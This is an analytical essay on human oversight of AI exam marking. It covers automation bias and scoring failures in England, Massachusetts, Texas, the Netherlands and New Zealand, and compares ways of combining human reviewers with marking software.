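The formula treats every mark as right or wrong, which suits short answers better than essays. A university could adapt it by counting an essay mark as wrong if its degree class differs from the one a panel of experts agreed on. By that standard e would probably be much higher than 5%, since the best current models often put undergraduate work in a different class than staff do. The formula also gives a one-mark slip the same weight as an error that loses someone a university place.

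### The numbers that institutions rarely have

An exam office knows N from its entry list, and it can estimate review time from the marking platform's logs if the platform keeps the right ones. Finding the other quantities takes deliberate work.

A vendor will usually supply an accuracy figure, but e depends on the students and the questions, so the university needs independent marks for a sample of its own scripts. To find h and f, it has to know which machine marks were right before the reviewers saw them. Exam boards test examiners' accuracy by seeding their work with scripts that already have an agreed mark. The university could do the same with its reviewers, but some of the seeded scripts would need to show a wrong machine mark and others a right one.

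To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a university would need around 90 scripts with wrong marks, which is nearly all the errors in the example exam. To estimate a spoil rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, it would need about 1,500 scripts with right marks. A national exam board could collect that many scripts. A department with four markers could pool several years of results, but it would learn little about any one marker.

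The number of marks that reviewers change is much easier to count, but it is a poor substitute because it does not separate corrections from mistakes. In the careful review above, reviewers changed 79 marks, correcting 60 and getting 19 wrong. Suppose another team reviewed the same marks and also changed 79, but corrected only 20 and got 59 wrong. The first team would leave 59 wrong marks and the second 139, which is more than the 100 that were wrong before review.

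### "No efficiency gain"

In Ofqual's working paper, Williamson's first observation about having software mark every response and a person review each one is "No efficiency gain". Williamson also notes anchoring, the risk of uncritical review, and the need for a second marker to settle disagreements.

If "reviewed" means that someone reads the whole answer and applies the mark scheme, a review takes nearly as long as marking, because that is most of what marking involves. The board would then pay for nearly the same hours, plus the software. The review in the example took 100 hours instead of 400 because the reviewers read less, or at least thought less about what they read.

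Post-results reviews offer a comparison. When a school queries a GCSE mark, an examiner checks whether the original marker applied the mark scheme correctly, but the script "is NOT re-marked", according to Nonsuch High School for Girls' *GCSE Post-Results Services*. Even so, boards charge schools between £44.85 and £67.75 for a standard review of one paper in summer 2026, according to the fee list *Post-Results Services*. That is roughly ten times what an examiner earns for marking a typical script. The price isn't a measure of the examiner's time, because it also covers administration and boards may set it partly to discourage weak requests. Still, it suggests that an individual check with a proper record is unlikely to cost only a few pence.

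A good reply to Williamson's remark is that saving time is the most common reason for using AI in marking, but not the only one. Williamson also mentions better consistency and a greater sense of fairness. A board could accept spending the same hours in return for marks that depend less on who reads the script. It would also collect many paired machine and human judgements, which Williamson thinks could be very helpful for research. For coursework, the gain might be fuller feedback, as it was with FeedbackWriter in the economics course.

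A board that buys software for consistency should still check accuracy, since markers who see the same machine mark may agree with each other because they all repeat its errors. Bauckham (2026), the chief regulator at Ofqual, says in *Ofqual boss* that classroom teachers lose some understanding of their students' work if they don't read it themselves. He thinks AI is more promising for quality assurance and for training markers than for marking itself.

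A second reading of disputed marks would take fairly little time. In the example, another marker could spend 12 minutes on each of the 79 changed scripts and finish in about 16 hours. If that marker restored all 19 correct marks that had been wrongly changed and kept the 60 corrections, 40 wrong marks would remain instead of 59, because nobody had questioned those 40.

### Reading review times and override rates

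A university that can't measure h and f can still easily record how long reviewers spend on each script and how often they override the proposed mark. Either figure can suggest a problem but isn't enough to prove it.

Online marking makes examiners' working times easier to see. JCQ, which represents the exam boards, says senior examiners can monitor what times of day an examiner works and how long each session lasts. Very short and very long times are the most informative. If a marker has a 2,000-word essay open for 40 seconds, she almost certainly didn't read it all in that time, though she may have read it earlier on paper or in another program. But 40 seconds may be plenty for a short calculation. Pei and colleagues excluded assignments that took graders under five seconds per submission because they thought such simple tasks would distort the results.

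A long review time proves even less than a short one, since the clock keeps running when the marker takes a break. It is more useful to check whether review time rises with the length of the answer. If a marker spends 90 seconds on every essay, whether it has 800 words or 2,500, she is probably not reading to the end.

Override rates are harder to interpret, as reviews of human marks show. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that exam boards left 62.7% of reviewed GCSE marks unchanged in summer 2025. Among the papers with the most requests, the share of reviews that changed a mark ranged from about 10% for a WJEC drama paper to 76% for an AQA economics paper. The papers differ in how much room they leave for judgement, and perhaps in how well the first examiners marked them, so this gap doesn't measure how careful the reviewers were. Schools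 also choose which scripts to query, so none of these rates would apply to a review of every script.

A low override rate on machine marks is ambiguous for the same reasons as a high confirmation rate under data protection law. It is a stronger warning sign when review times are also short. Suppose four markers get randomly chosen scripts from the same exam. Three of them change about 8% of marks and take six minutes per script, while the fourth changes 1% and takes one minute. The software is no more accurate on her scripts than on the others', so a senior examiner should re-mark some of them. She may be quick and right, and the other three may be making needless changes.

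Either figure would become less reliable as a measure if it were used as a target. Markers who must spend at least five minutes on each script can leave it open without reading it. If they must change at least 5% of marks, they will change correct ones when they need to. In the example, this second requirement could easily raise the spoil rate from 1% to 3%, which would leave 97 wrong marks instead of 59 even if the reviewers caught as many errors as before.

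## What happened when automated systems decided grades and flagged students

Schools and exam bodies rarely publish review times or override rates, so most public evidence about human checks comes from cases that went wrong. This sample is skewed, because a newspaper will report that a child got zero for a good essay, but not that a marker corrected another zero before the results came out. The cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often. New Zealand is a partial exception, because its exam authority has published figures on a machine-marking programme that seems to work fairly well.

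### England's 2020 grades

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked schools what grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and how the student ranked among classmates taking it. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade each school should get, mainly from the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. Few people would call this model AI, and the AI Act might not cover it.

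Teachers had a lot of influence over the model's inputs but could not change the grades it produced. Nobody checked a calculated grade against the student's own work. A student had little chance of getting an A* if no one at her school had recently achieved one, however good she was. Where a school had very few students in a subject, the model relied on the teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes.

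On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teachers' grades. A school could appeal if, for example, the exam board had used the wrong data, but a student couldn't challenge her teachers' judgement of her. Appeals didn't resolve the problem, and after four days of protests the government and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. By then some students had lost their university places.

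The remedy was also inaccurate. The share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Without exam scripts, there was no good way to tell which students' grades were wrong under either method.

### A zero for a good essay in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tests its pupils each year with the MCAS, which includes English essays in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE). Software now scores the essays, using examples that people have scored. People also score 10% of the essays so that the department can look for discrepancies, while software alone scores the other 90%.

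Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July 2025 that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. Two of the scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The software had given the third essay a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

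The department blamed a temporary technical issue that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. Its contractor, Cognia, rescored them, and the department says it resolved the issue in early August. Families usually get their full reports in the fall, so the correction probably came before most of them saw a wrong score. The department also said the issue affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures don't quite match, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten per district.

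The human scorers did not find the problem first, possibly because no one compared the scores essay by essay before they went out. If the department chose its 10% at random, about 140 of the faulty essays should also have had a human score. That many errors would barely change an average agreement figure based on 75,000 essays, but a zero beside a human six should stand out when individual scores are compared. The sample may also have missed the affected batches, or the scorers may have reached those essays too late.

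Crocker-Roberge suggested that scoring 10% by hand may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would have helped, but it could not replace the Lowell teacher's knowledge of her pupils' writing, which made a zero look wrong to her before anyone had rescored the essay.

### Errors in simpler scoring

Texas also uses software to score written answers in its state tests, and people review at least a quarter of them. The Texas Tribune reports that the state later changed some scores, which raised the A-F ratings of nine schools and five districts. The Texas Education Agency said that its automated engine had scored none of the affected answers.

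The errors were in "text entry" questions, where a student types a number, a word or a short phrase. These answers seem to need the least judgement, and a simple answer key can probably handle most of them. But if the key leaves out an acceptable answer, every student who gives that answer loses the point. The agency's content experts, who were assigned to review scores each year, found the errors by looking across many students' answers to the same question.

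An older American case, which didn't involve modern AI, shows how a scoring error can harm students. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reports that a contractor's error gave more than 47,000 Minnesota students wrong scores on a basic mathematics test. Of these, 7,930 were told they had failed when they had passed. They included 54 final-year students who didn't get their diplomas because they needed to pass the test. Officials discovered the error over the summer, too late for those students to graduate on time.

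In the second case, even the recheck was incomplete. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, admitted in March 2006 that it had given 4,000 students wrong scores the previous October. *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes* (Honawar, 2006) reports that less than two weeks later the Board found another 375 students whose scores were too low. Its scoring company had failed to recheck 27,000 of the 495,000 tests. The company thought damp answer sheets might have caused the errors. Many American universities have application deadlines in January, so a correction in March was of limited use to some applicants.

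### Dutch students under suspicion

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays higher grants to students who live away from their parents. For about a decade from 2012, it used an algorithm to help choose which of these students to investigate for fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnic background, but the three factors together disproportionately flagged students with a migration background.

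People were involved at every later stage. Staff used the scores to choose cases, and inspectors visited students' addresses. An inspector could close a case if the suspicion was unfounded. But inspectors could not correct the selection, because they never visited the students with low scores and so had nothing to compare their cases with. Even if inspectors judged every case correctly, the agency would still catch more fraud among the groups it searched more often.

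Journalists drew attention to the pattern in 2023, after lawyers noticed how many of their accused clients had a migration background. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, some of whom had waited years for it.

A student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had a different problem with the software that monitored her online exams during the pandemic. She said it repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to take the exams. She suspected it worked badly for people with dark skin. A reviewer who only checks the recordings for cheating might never notice this problem, because the harm is stress and lost time rather than an accusation.

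She took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found in December 2022 that there was reason to suspect discrimination. In October 2023 it accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The ruling doesn't prove that the software treated everyone equally. The case took about three years to settle, though the university could have tested the software for bias before the first exam.

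### How New Zealand divides the marking

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) runs a writing test that students usually take in Year 10, at about 14 or 15. They must meet this literacy requirement to gain NCEA, the country's main school qualification. Software has marked the test since May 2025. Each student writes two pieces, and the software scores each from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

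According to official papers NZQA released, the software marked more than 55,000 assessments in that first round. Experienced markers re-marked 36% of them, concentrating on those near the pass mark. Under NZQA's plan, the human mark automatically replaced the machine mark wherever the two differed. The 43 markers had an average of about 460 assessments each.

NZQA created its current model in 2024, trialled it on assessments from September 2025 and first used it for live marking in May 2026. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), by two researchers at the New Zealand Council for Educational Research, describes which scripts went to human markers. About 10,000 were close to the pass mark, the system had flagged about another 5,500 for low confidence or a safety concern, and up to 1,000 had unusually low or high scores. Together these made up about 30% of all scripts.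 The markers did not see the machine's scores.

Marking without seeing the machine's scores prevents anchoring on them, but it is slower than checking a proposed mark. NZQA saves human time by having the software alone mark 70% of the scripts.

The benefit so far is speed. Students got their results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024, partly because of other changes to the process, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. This gives schools more time to help students who failed prepare to sit the test again. NZQA's chief executive did not expect AI marking to save money in the short to medium term, because connecting the software to existing systems was expensive.

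The software's scores agreed well with human scores. On the scripts that people also marked in May 2026, the software's total out of 16 was within one point of the human total for 84.5% of the pieces of writing, and the QWK was 0.872. Dong and Darr compared almost 130,000 individual scores and found that only 254 differed by two points or more, including 19 that differed by three or four. Those 19 are the closest equivalent to the Lowell zero, but in these cases a person had already marked the script independently.

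### What the New Zealand figures leave open

Nobody has published a comparable figure for the 70% of scripts that only the software marked. The software may well do better on them, because NZQA sent people the scripts it expected the software to struggle with. But the human-marked scripts also included many with extreme scores, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise QWK. Dong and Darr warn against treating their results as estimates for all scripts, and recommend that people also mark a random sample of 500 to 1,000. This would help a good deal and add little to the 16,500 scripts that people already mark.

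The evidence does not establish the claim in NZQA's 2025 talking points that the first round's results were at least as accurate as human marking of the same work. In NZQA's large pilot, the software and human markers agreed about 80% of the time. NZQA compared this with three rates for human marking: 87% when supervisors check exam marking, 83% when students ask for reconsideration, and 75% when outside moderators check schools' own assessments. None of these rates comes from a second person independently marking the same writing tests.

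It also estimated that agreement would rise from 80% to 93% if people re-marked 20,000 of an expected 50,000 scripts. Some of that rise is true by definition, because the human mark replaces the machine mark. On the same estimate, about 3,500 scripts would keep a machine mark that a human marker might not have given. Human markers also disagree with each other, so not all of these marks would be wrong.

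The software's scores for content, language and structure also correlated more strongly with each other (0.90 to 0.93) than human scores did (0.61 to 0.63). A student with good ideas and poor organisation might therefore get much the same score for both. This may hardly affect whether she passes, but it makes the scores less useful to a teacher deciding what she should work on.

Dong and Darr found no substantial extra bias against any group they examined. But their tables show that in all eight comparisons from the last two rounds, the software put Pacific students slightly further behind other students than human markers did. The difference was always less than a tenth of a point, and the scripts weren't a random sample, so this is a reason to keep monitoring the software, not evidence of serious unfairness.

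The flagging system also needs monitoring. A language model helps decide which scripts are unusual enough for a person to read, and Dong and Darr suggest that students could write text designed to manipulate it. They consider this unlikely because students probably don't know how the flags work. Another problem is that 1,360 of the responses flagged in September 2025 were blank. Simple software could have removed them, leaving markers more time to read real writing.

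Their most questionable suggestion is to send fewer scripts near the pass mark to people, or to let markers review the software's scores instead of marking blind, because people and software agree so often on these scripts. Sending fewer scripts gives up some protection but keeps the remaining human marks independent. If markers saw the software's scores, they could anchor on them, and near the pass mark a small change can decide whether a student passes. Any rise in agreement might only mean that markers were following the software.

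### The unions' objections

The dispute in New Zealand is partly about how far machine marking will spread. In August 2025 the education minister said NZQA was confident AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028. Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reports that the PPTA, a secondary teachers' union, doubted this. Amos, speaking for Auckland principals, called marking all student work with AI "a dangerous line" but was open to using it in moderation (RNZ, 2025).

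The evidence from one writing test doesn't justify the minister's forecast. NZQA's chief executive had written in March 2025 that the test was better suited to AI marking because it was tightly defined, and that it was too early to judge AI marking of ordinary end-of-year exams. NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* describes a plan to try the software on past papers from some of those exams. Dong and Darr think each new kind of assessment would need its own training data and tests of accuracy and fairness.

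In 2025 New Zealand's Ministry of Education advised teachers to avoid marking with AI, but it has since changed its guidance. The PPTA's president, Chris Abercrombie, responded that AI must support teachers' judgement and not replace it, that human oversight is essential, and that students should know when a teacher has used AI, according to Newstalk ZB. He also said some young people don't want a machine to mark their work. The Otago Daily Times covered the union's position in September 2026 under the headline *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

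Abercrombie's point about the relationship between teacher and student is stronger for classroom work than for NZQA's writing test, because outside markers already marked that test instead of the students' own teachers. His point about oversight applies more directly. NZQA's prepared answers for the public describe its AI as "a member of the team" whose work subject specialists check. In the first round, specialists checked 36% of the scripts. NZQA can reasonably reply that it checks the scripts where an error is most likely to change a result, but a student whose script was marked only by the software might find that description inaccurate.

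NZEI Te Riu Roa, another teachers' union, has complained about a different government tool, SMART. It says some teachers reported that the tool ignored the quality of writing and gave different scripts identical marks based on word count. If so, the tool shares the weakness of the word-counting system that Rangel and Davalos built. But these are teachers' reports passed on by a union, not a test of the tool, and they don't show that NZQA's model has the same fault. The union also wants teachers to help write national guidance on AI, which would give them a way to raise such problems.

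At the University of Auckland, members of a third union have made AI part of their pay and conditions talks. The Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026) says they want staff to help design any AI systems the university introduces. They also say redesigning assessments because students use AI has caused "huge workloads", with no extra resources. If that is right, the redesign work may already take up any hours that marking software saves.

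### Who found the errors, and when

| Case | What people could see and change | Who exposed the problem | Was the remedy in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2020 | Teachers supplied grades and ranks but could not change the result | Students and schools | For most, but some had lost university places |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | Scorers marked 10% of essays, and schools could query early results | A teacher | Probably, for most families |
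| Texas | Experts could rescore answers across many students | The agency's own reviewers | School ratings rose afterwards |
| Dutch student finance | Inspectors could close a case but saw only selected students | Lawyers and journalists | No, often years late |
| Amsterdam exam monitoring | The student could complain, but the check was for cheating | The student | No, it took about three years |
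| New Zealand | Markers re-marked about a third of scripts, and their marks prevailed | The assigned markers, as a matter of routine | Yes, for the scripts they read |

People outside the official check exposed the problem in four of these six cases. That proportion means little, because an error that an assigned reviewer catches before results day seldom becomes a case. Comparing what the reviewers could see is more informative. In Texas and New Zealand, they could see students' answers and judge them afresh. The Dutch inspectors saw only the people the algorithm had picked out, and the English teachers saw the final grades too late to change them.

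The Massachusetts complaint worked unusually well, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The state releases early results to school districts and gives them time to report problems. The teacher could compare the scores with the essays, and her district reported her doubts. The contractor then looked for every essay affected by the same scoring fault. If the state had treated the complaint as an appeal about three essays, it would have corrected only those scores and left nearly 1,400 wrong.

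Complaints also tend to be about grades that are too low. If a good essay gets a zero, the student or her teacher will probably complain, but a student who gets a six for a poor essay has little reason to. Small errors are easy to miss. An appeals process is therefore best at finding large errors that hurt students who have someone to speak up for them.

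## Ways to arrange human review, and how each stands up

Exam boards can't rely on complaints, so they have to find errors before results day. In her working paper for Ofqual, Williamson compares five ways of combining software with human markers. The table applies them to the 600-script economics exam, assuming that a person needs 12 minutes to mark a script from scratch and three minutes for a quick review. Without software, the marking would take 120 hours.

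| Arrangement | Human hours | Fit with Article 14 | Fit with Ofqual's sole-marker ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person re-marks a 10% sample | 12 | Possible, if the examiner can hold back the results | Breaks it for 540 scripts |
| A person reviews every machine mark | 30 for a quick review, about 120 for a full one | Good on paper | Depends on whether the marker judges the work |
| Human and machine mark in parallel | 120, plus perhaps 44 to 78 to settle differences | Good | Complies |
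| Only flagged scripts go to people | 36 if the software flags 30%, 84 if it flags 70% | Possible, with checks on the unflagged scripts | Breaks it for the unflagged scripts |
| Human and machine mark different criteria | About 100 | Depends on whether a person can check the machine's part | Unsettled |

The hours leave out the work of testing the software. The last two columns are interpretations of the rules, not official rulings.

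### Checking a sample

The software marks all 600 scripts, a senior examiner re-marks 60 chosen at random, and the university releases the results if the two sets of marks are close enough. This check can show whether the software is generally too harsh, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If the software has given three good essays a zero, there is a 73% chance that the sample includes none of them.

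The university also needs to decide before the exam what it will do if the sample turns up a wrong mark, because with results due in two days it will be tempted to treat the error as a one-off. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every script if nobody could explain the error, which in this exam would take another 108 hours. If someone could explain it, people could re-mark only the affected scripts, but they would then judge those students by slightly different criteria from the rest.

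Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at each script, so it may allow sampling, but Ofqual's ban doesn't allow it. Even without the ban, an exam board would have to prove that the machine marks were valid, reliable and unbiased, and Williamson notes that experts haven't agreed on what evidence would be enough.

### Reviewing every machine mark

A marker opens each script with the software's proposed mark beside it, then confirms or changes the mark. Ideally, a second marker looks at the scripts where the first disagrees with the software. This arrangement fits Article 14 well because the first marker can override any mark, but seeing the proposed mark could anchor her judgement on every script. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from an awarding organisation, says assessors remain fully accountable for their marks when they use AI. This accountability gives them a reason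 to be careful but doesn't give them more time to review each script.

Reviewing one script at a time is also a bad way to catch a small, consistent bias. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the AI's total marks correlated at 0.97 with human totals but were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though the AI had structured rubrics. The researchers rely on human review of every grade to protect students near grade boundaries, but a reviewer would hardly notice two-thirds of a mark on any one script. To find a bias like this, an exam office has to compare many machine marks with marks given by people who haven't seen the machine's.

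### Marking in parallel

The staff time needed for parallel marking depends on how many scripts go to a further marker. Corsi and colleagues found that human and machine marks for British psychology assignments fell in different degree classes 37% to 65% of the time. At that rate, a further marker would need 44 to 78 hours if the university sent them every such script. The university would probably send fewer if it sent only those with a gap of ten marks or more.

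Using a second marker is appealing because studies of human double marking have found that it improves reliability. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a study in which four teachers marked essay answers from 290 biology scripts. The average correlation between their marks was 0.64, rising to 0.84 when the researchers averaged the marks in pairs. In another experiment, adding a second marker improved reliability more than adding any further marker did.

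Double marking may have little effect on grades, however. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports Ofqual's estimate that double marking English exams would give the correct grade to about one more pupil in 100. Adding a third marker when the first two differed widely would raise this to about four more in 100, but would require at least 2.5 times as many markers. For one 16-mark business studies question, double marking reduced the chance of a correct grade by about two percentage points.

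Software could supply the second mark without doubling the number of markers, but it isn't equivalent to a second person. Averaging two people's marks helps because their random errors partly cancel out, but much of the software's error is systematic and would carry into the average. Suppose a marker gives an essay 72 and the software gives it 60. The average is 66, the same mark the anchored marker gave in the earlier psychology example. It is safer to use the software's mark only to decide which scripts need another reader.

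Parallel marking's main weakness is that it can't catch errors the person and the software share. If a tired marker gives 62 to an essay that deserves 72, and the software also gives it 62, nobody checks the mark. This could easily happen, because current models tend to undermark the best undergraduate work. Williamson adds that whoever resolves discrepancies must understand the likely errors of both the person and the software, and that the exam board should monitor whether some groups of students have more discrepancies than others.

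### Sending only flagged scripts to people

In New Zealand's writing test, people re-mark only the flagged scripts. If the economics exam had the same flagging rate of about 30%, people would mark 180 scripts. The saving shrinks quickly if the software often has low confidence in its marking, as in the calculus trial, where people had to review 70% of the items.

Flagging works only if it picks out the scripts that the software marks badly, and the models' confidence was useless for this in the British tests. Flagging scripts near a grade boundary is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the software detecting its own errors. But it misses an excellent essay that the software has placed in the middle of a lower grade. Williamson also sees a risk to fairness, since people and software would in practice apply slightly different criteria to students in the same exam.

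e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from a professional body for digital assessment, is more optimistic. It describes a project with more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses, in which people reviewed the low-confidence ones. The association doesn't name the project or give a separate figure for the responses that no person saw, and that figure matters most for judging this arrangement.

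### Splitting the criteria

Software might mark an essay's language and structure while a person marks its argument and use of evidence. The person still has to read the whole essay, so the estimate of 100 hours is based on her saving only two minutes per script.

Williamson warns that students could get credit for the same quality in both marks. The risk is real if the software's scores for different criteria are as closely correlated as they were in New Zealand. The software's mark for structure might then partly reflect the quality of the ideas, which the human marker would also reward.

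People may also give the software the wrong criteria, as some of the Belgian teaching assistants would have done for language. The student's total would include human judgement, but her language mark might not. An exam board should ask Ofqual how the sole-marker ban applies before relying on this distinction.

### Remedies that researchers have tried with graders

Hiding the first mark makes a second marker more independent. In a 1979 study summarised in AQA's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Roger Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of them with the original marks and comments removed. The examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 marks when they could see the original marks and comments, and 5.51 when they couldn't.

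In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro found that examiners re-marked five or six English or classical Greek scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks, although some had expected annotated scripts to be quicker. Showing careful markers a proposed mark may therefore not speed them up.

But a more independent mark isn't always more accurate. For Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), 32 senior examiners re-marked or reviewed scripts from three exams, using scripts whose marks schools had queried. The original marks were within two marks of the estimated correct mark on 74% of scripts. When two examiners marked a clean copy separately and then agreed on a mark, this rose to 86%. A single examiner reviewing the script with the original marks visible came a fairly close second, and was more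 accurate than a single examiner marking a clean copy.

Ofqual estimated the correct mark by averaging the clean re-marks, which should have slightly favoured the clean methods and so makes the result more convincing. A likely explanation is that a reviewer who sees a colleague's marks and comments can draw on two opinions, whereas someone marking a clean copy can introduce her own mistakes. A machine mark would help in the same way only if it were about as good as a trained examiner's. None of these studies used machine marks, and software that tends to give marks too close to the middle of the range could lead an accurate marker away from the correct mark.

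The best evidence from graders therefore supports marking independently first and settling differences afterwards. Graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) took the first step by writing their own rubrics and scoring an AI's answers before they saw the automated rubric or score. The researchers did this to check the automated scores, so the study shows that software can enforce this order, but not that the order makes graders more accurate.

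Exam boards test examiners with "seeds", which are items that senior examiners have already agreed a mark for. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner doesn't know which items they are or what mark was agreed. If a university tests its human reviewers this way, by mixing in machine marks it knows to be right or wrong, it should use scripts from past students so that a missed error can't affect a real result.

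At a 5% seeding rate, each of the four economics markers would get seven or eight seeds. If half the seeds had wrong marks, the whole team would see about 15 wrong marks, and its catch rate could be estimated only to within about 25 percentage points. Seeding could reveal a marker who accepts everything, but it can't rank careful markers. It mainly measures how well reviewers catch errors. Knowing that some marks are deliberately wrong might also keep reviewers alert, but these sources don't test that.

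Clear rules about when to change a mark may help too. Since 2016, Ofqual has told examiners who review queried scripts to correct only marking errors, not to substitute their own judgement. Schools Week reports that they followed this rule properly on 93% of sampled papers. On most of the others, they changed a mark that had no error. A similar rule for machine marks could lead reviewers to change fewer correct marks, but it would also make them defer to the software even when its mark was barely defensible.

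### Remedies tried mainly outside marking

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people decide before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known study of these features. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence that, in one-off decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such features failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

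*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, reports that forcing functions can make automation bias worse in some settings. A marker with 150 scripts would see the same prompt 150 times. One-off experiments can't show whether she would still think about it by the end, and she seems more likely to learn to click through it.

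The evidence on explanations is easier to apply to marking. In five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Checking is often easier for a maths answer, where the marker can follow a worked solution line by line, but seldom for a whole essay, because a marker can't confirm a mark of 64 without doing most of the work of marking. In some trials, marking tools have shown explanations to graders, but those trials didn't plant errors to see whether graders caught more of them.

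Training may help, though the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, which it attributes to education and training. But the cadets may already have differed from the public before they were trained, so this is weaker evidence than Skitka's experiment. In that experiment, training helped with only one of the two kinds of error. Exam boards already train markers together before each exam and could add examples of the software's typical errors at little cost.

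A minimum review time has the least support, because it can't make a marker read. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that findings conflict on how time pressure affects automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. A minimum makes more sense as a staffing rule that requires the university to budget enough hours for a full reading than as a timer on the marker's screen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. All of these differ between marking and the experiments above. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that Article 14's weak wording could reflect uncertainty about what causes the bias and how to remedy it. That uncertainty may be a good reason for legislators not to mandate a particular screen design, but a university can still test one with its own markers.

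### Whether an expert must judge every script

Students and teachers have reason to expect that someone who knows the subject will read an exam answer. Williamson describes qualifications as part of a social contract in which external experts judge students' best performances, whatever the students' background. She also quotes the assessment researchers Bennett and Zhang, who recommended keeping trained human markers unless there was broad evidence for using software alone, because people can understand what they read. An expert can also defend the mark later. Bauckham told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

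A rule requiring an expert doesn't guarantee expert judgement. A professor who confirms 150 marks in a day has hardly judged the work, and students may be worse off if everyone trusts the marks because she signed them. For short factual answers, she may also introduce more errors than she corrects. The case for requiring an expert is convincing for essays if the university pays for a full reading, but much less so if a person only has to approve each mark.

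### Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks they create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both for public review before using it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, which describes exam marking well.

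Under this approach, a university would have to show a regulator how many wrong marks its reviewers caught and how many correct marks they made wrong. Showing that four qualified people had access to an override button wouldn't be enough. This is feasible for a large exam system. Ofqual did something similar for appeals in a 2015 trial, which compared four review methods with an estimate of the correct mark.

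But a small department may never have enough scripts to show that its reviewers are effective, and evidence from one exam may not apply to another. Good average results also don't help a student whose essay nobody read, and she may have an individual right to human involvement under data protection law. Green's argument works better as an extra condition on human review than as a replacement for it. Regulators or national bodies could run the large trials, and each university could then use seeds and hidden marks to check that its markers weren't doing much worse than those in the trials.

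### Whether audited machines could mark alone

Supporters of machine marking can point out that human marking is far from perfect. Tes' *Ofqual chiefs should consider reform of exam marking reviews* cites research that puts a student's probability of getting the "definitive" grade at 0.96 in maths but only 0.6 in English. If software did better than that under a strict audit, adding human reviewers could make the results worse. The e-Assessment Association also argues that nobody should expect AI to be perfect, but it considers human oversight fundamental.

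*Marking consistency metrics an update* explains that exam boards call the mark senior examiners give a seed "definitive", and that another competent examiner may reasonably disagree with it. The English figure therefore doesn't mean that 40% of grades are wrong in the ordinary sense. The software's errors also tend to fall on the same kinds of students, while much human inconsistency is closer to random.

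An audit also goes out of date easily. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that grades depended on which model the researchers used and on what it had graded earlier in the same session. It recommends grading each submission in a separate session and warns that relying completely on the model could introduce systematic unfairness. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who want people to mark some answers to every new question to check the software's accuracy on it. They admit that this removes much of the saving. Machine-only marking is therefore more plausible for tests that use similar tasks every year than for exams with new essay questions each summer.

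This dispute is partly about whether people hold AI to a higher standard than human markers. Zerilli and colleagues argue that they do, in a 2019 paper that Williamson discusses. They consider it unrealistic to demand complete transparency from software, since nobody can fully inspect a human marker's reasoning either.

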